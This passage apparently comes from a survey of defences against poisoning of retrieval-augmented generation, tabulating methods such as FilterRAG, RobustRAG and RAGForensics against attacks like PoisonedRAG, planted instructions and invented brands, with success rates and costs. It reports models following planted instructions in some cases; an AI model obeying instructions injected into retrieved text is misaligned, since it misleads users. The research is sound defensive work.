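| Source | Re-ranking by publisher | Invented brand on three pages | Fooled rate down from 50.4% to 42.1% | No legitimate recommendations discarded |
| Passage | Perplexity and related measures | Promotional sentence in a snippet | None with the usual filter | Would discard genuine posts |
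| Passage | Screening by a language model | None | Not measured | 7–61% more model calls |
| Passage | FilterRAG | PoisonedRAG | Success down from 82–94% to 3–9% | 3–8 points of accuracy with GPT-3.5 |
| Passage | TRIS, default setup | PoisonedRAG | Success down from 64–87% to 3–14% | 2–16 points below accuracy without an attack |
| Passage and generation | Page cleaning and required citations | Planted instructions | Instructions followed in 4.7% of cases, down from 24.9% | For cleaning, about 3% more time and 2 points fewer questions answered |
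| Generation | RobustRAG | Planted facts and commands, one passage in ten | Success at most 15%, with a guarantee for some questions | Many model calls; weaker long answers |
| Generation | ReliabilityRAG | Planted command, one page in ten | Biography score of 79.0 instead of 9.8 | One answer per page and 45 comparisons |
| Generation | Skeptical prompt | Invented brand on three pages | None; fooled rate up 10.5 points | More answers naming the invented brand |
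| After generation | Prior filter | Invented brand on three pages | 95% of invented brands removed | 68% of legitimate recommendations lost |
| After generation | Agreement filter | Invented brand on three pages | 90% of invented brands removed | 63% of legitimate recommendations lost |
| After generation | Comparing reports | Promotional sentence in a snippet | None | Needs a clean report |
| Before the answer | TRACE | PoisonedRAG | 88% of attacks detected | 13% false alarms, or 39% when honest sources agree |
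| After generation | RAGForensics | PoisonedRAG | 85–99% of attacks detected | Needs a suspect answer; 5–17 seconds per question |

Some of these defences work less well against stronger attacks, and Xu and colleagues found that few studies test a defence against an attacker who knows about it.

Their survey also shows how little of this research addresses web-content pollution. Of the 56 defence papers they reviewed, only four focus on the source of the text, although most attacks start there. Two of the four record where documents came from, and the other two, RAGForensics and *Who Taught the Lie?*, are tracing methods. Someone posting on a public forum usually doesn't know the questions in advance, but only two of the 56 defences deal with such attackers, and both protect private data rather than the accuracy of answers.
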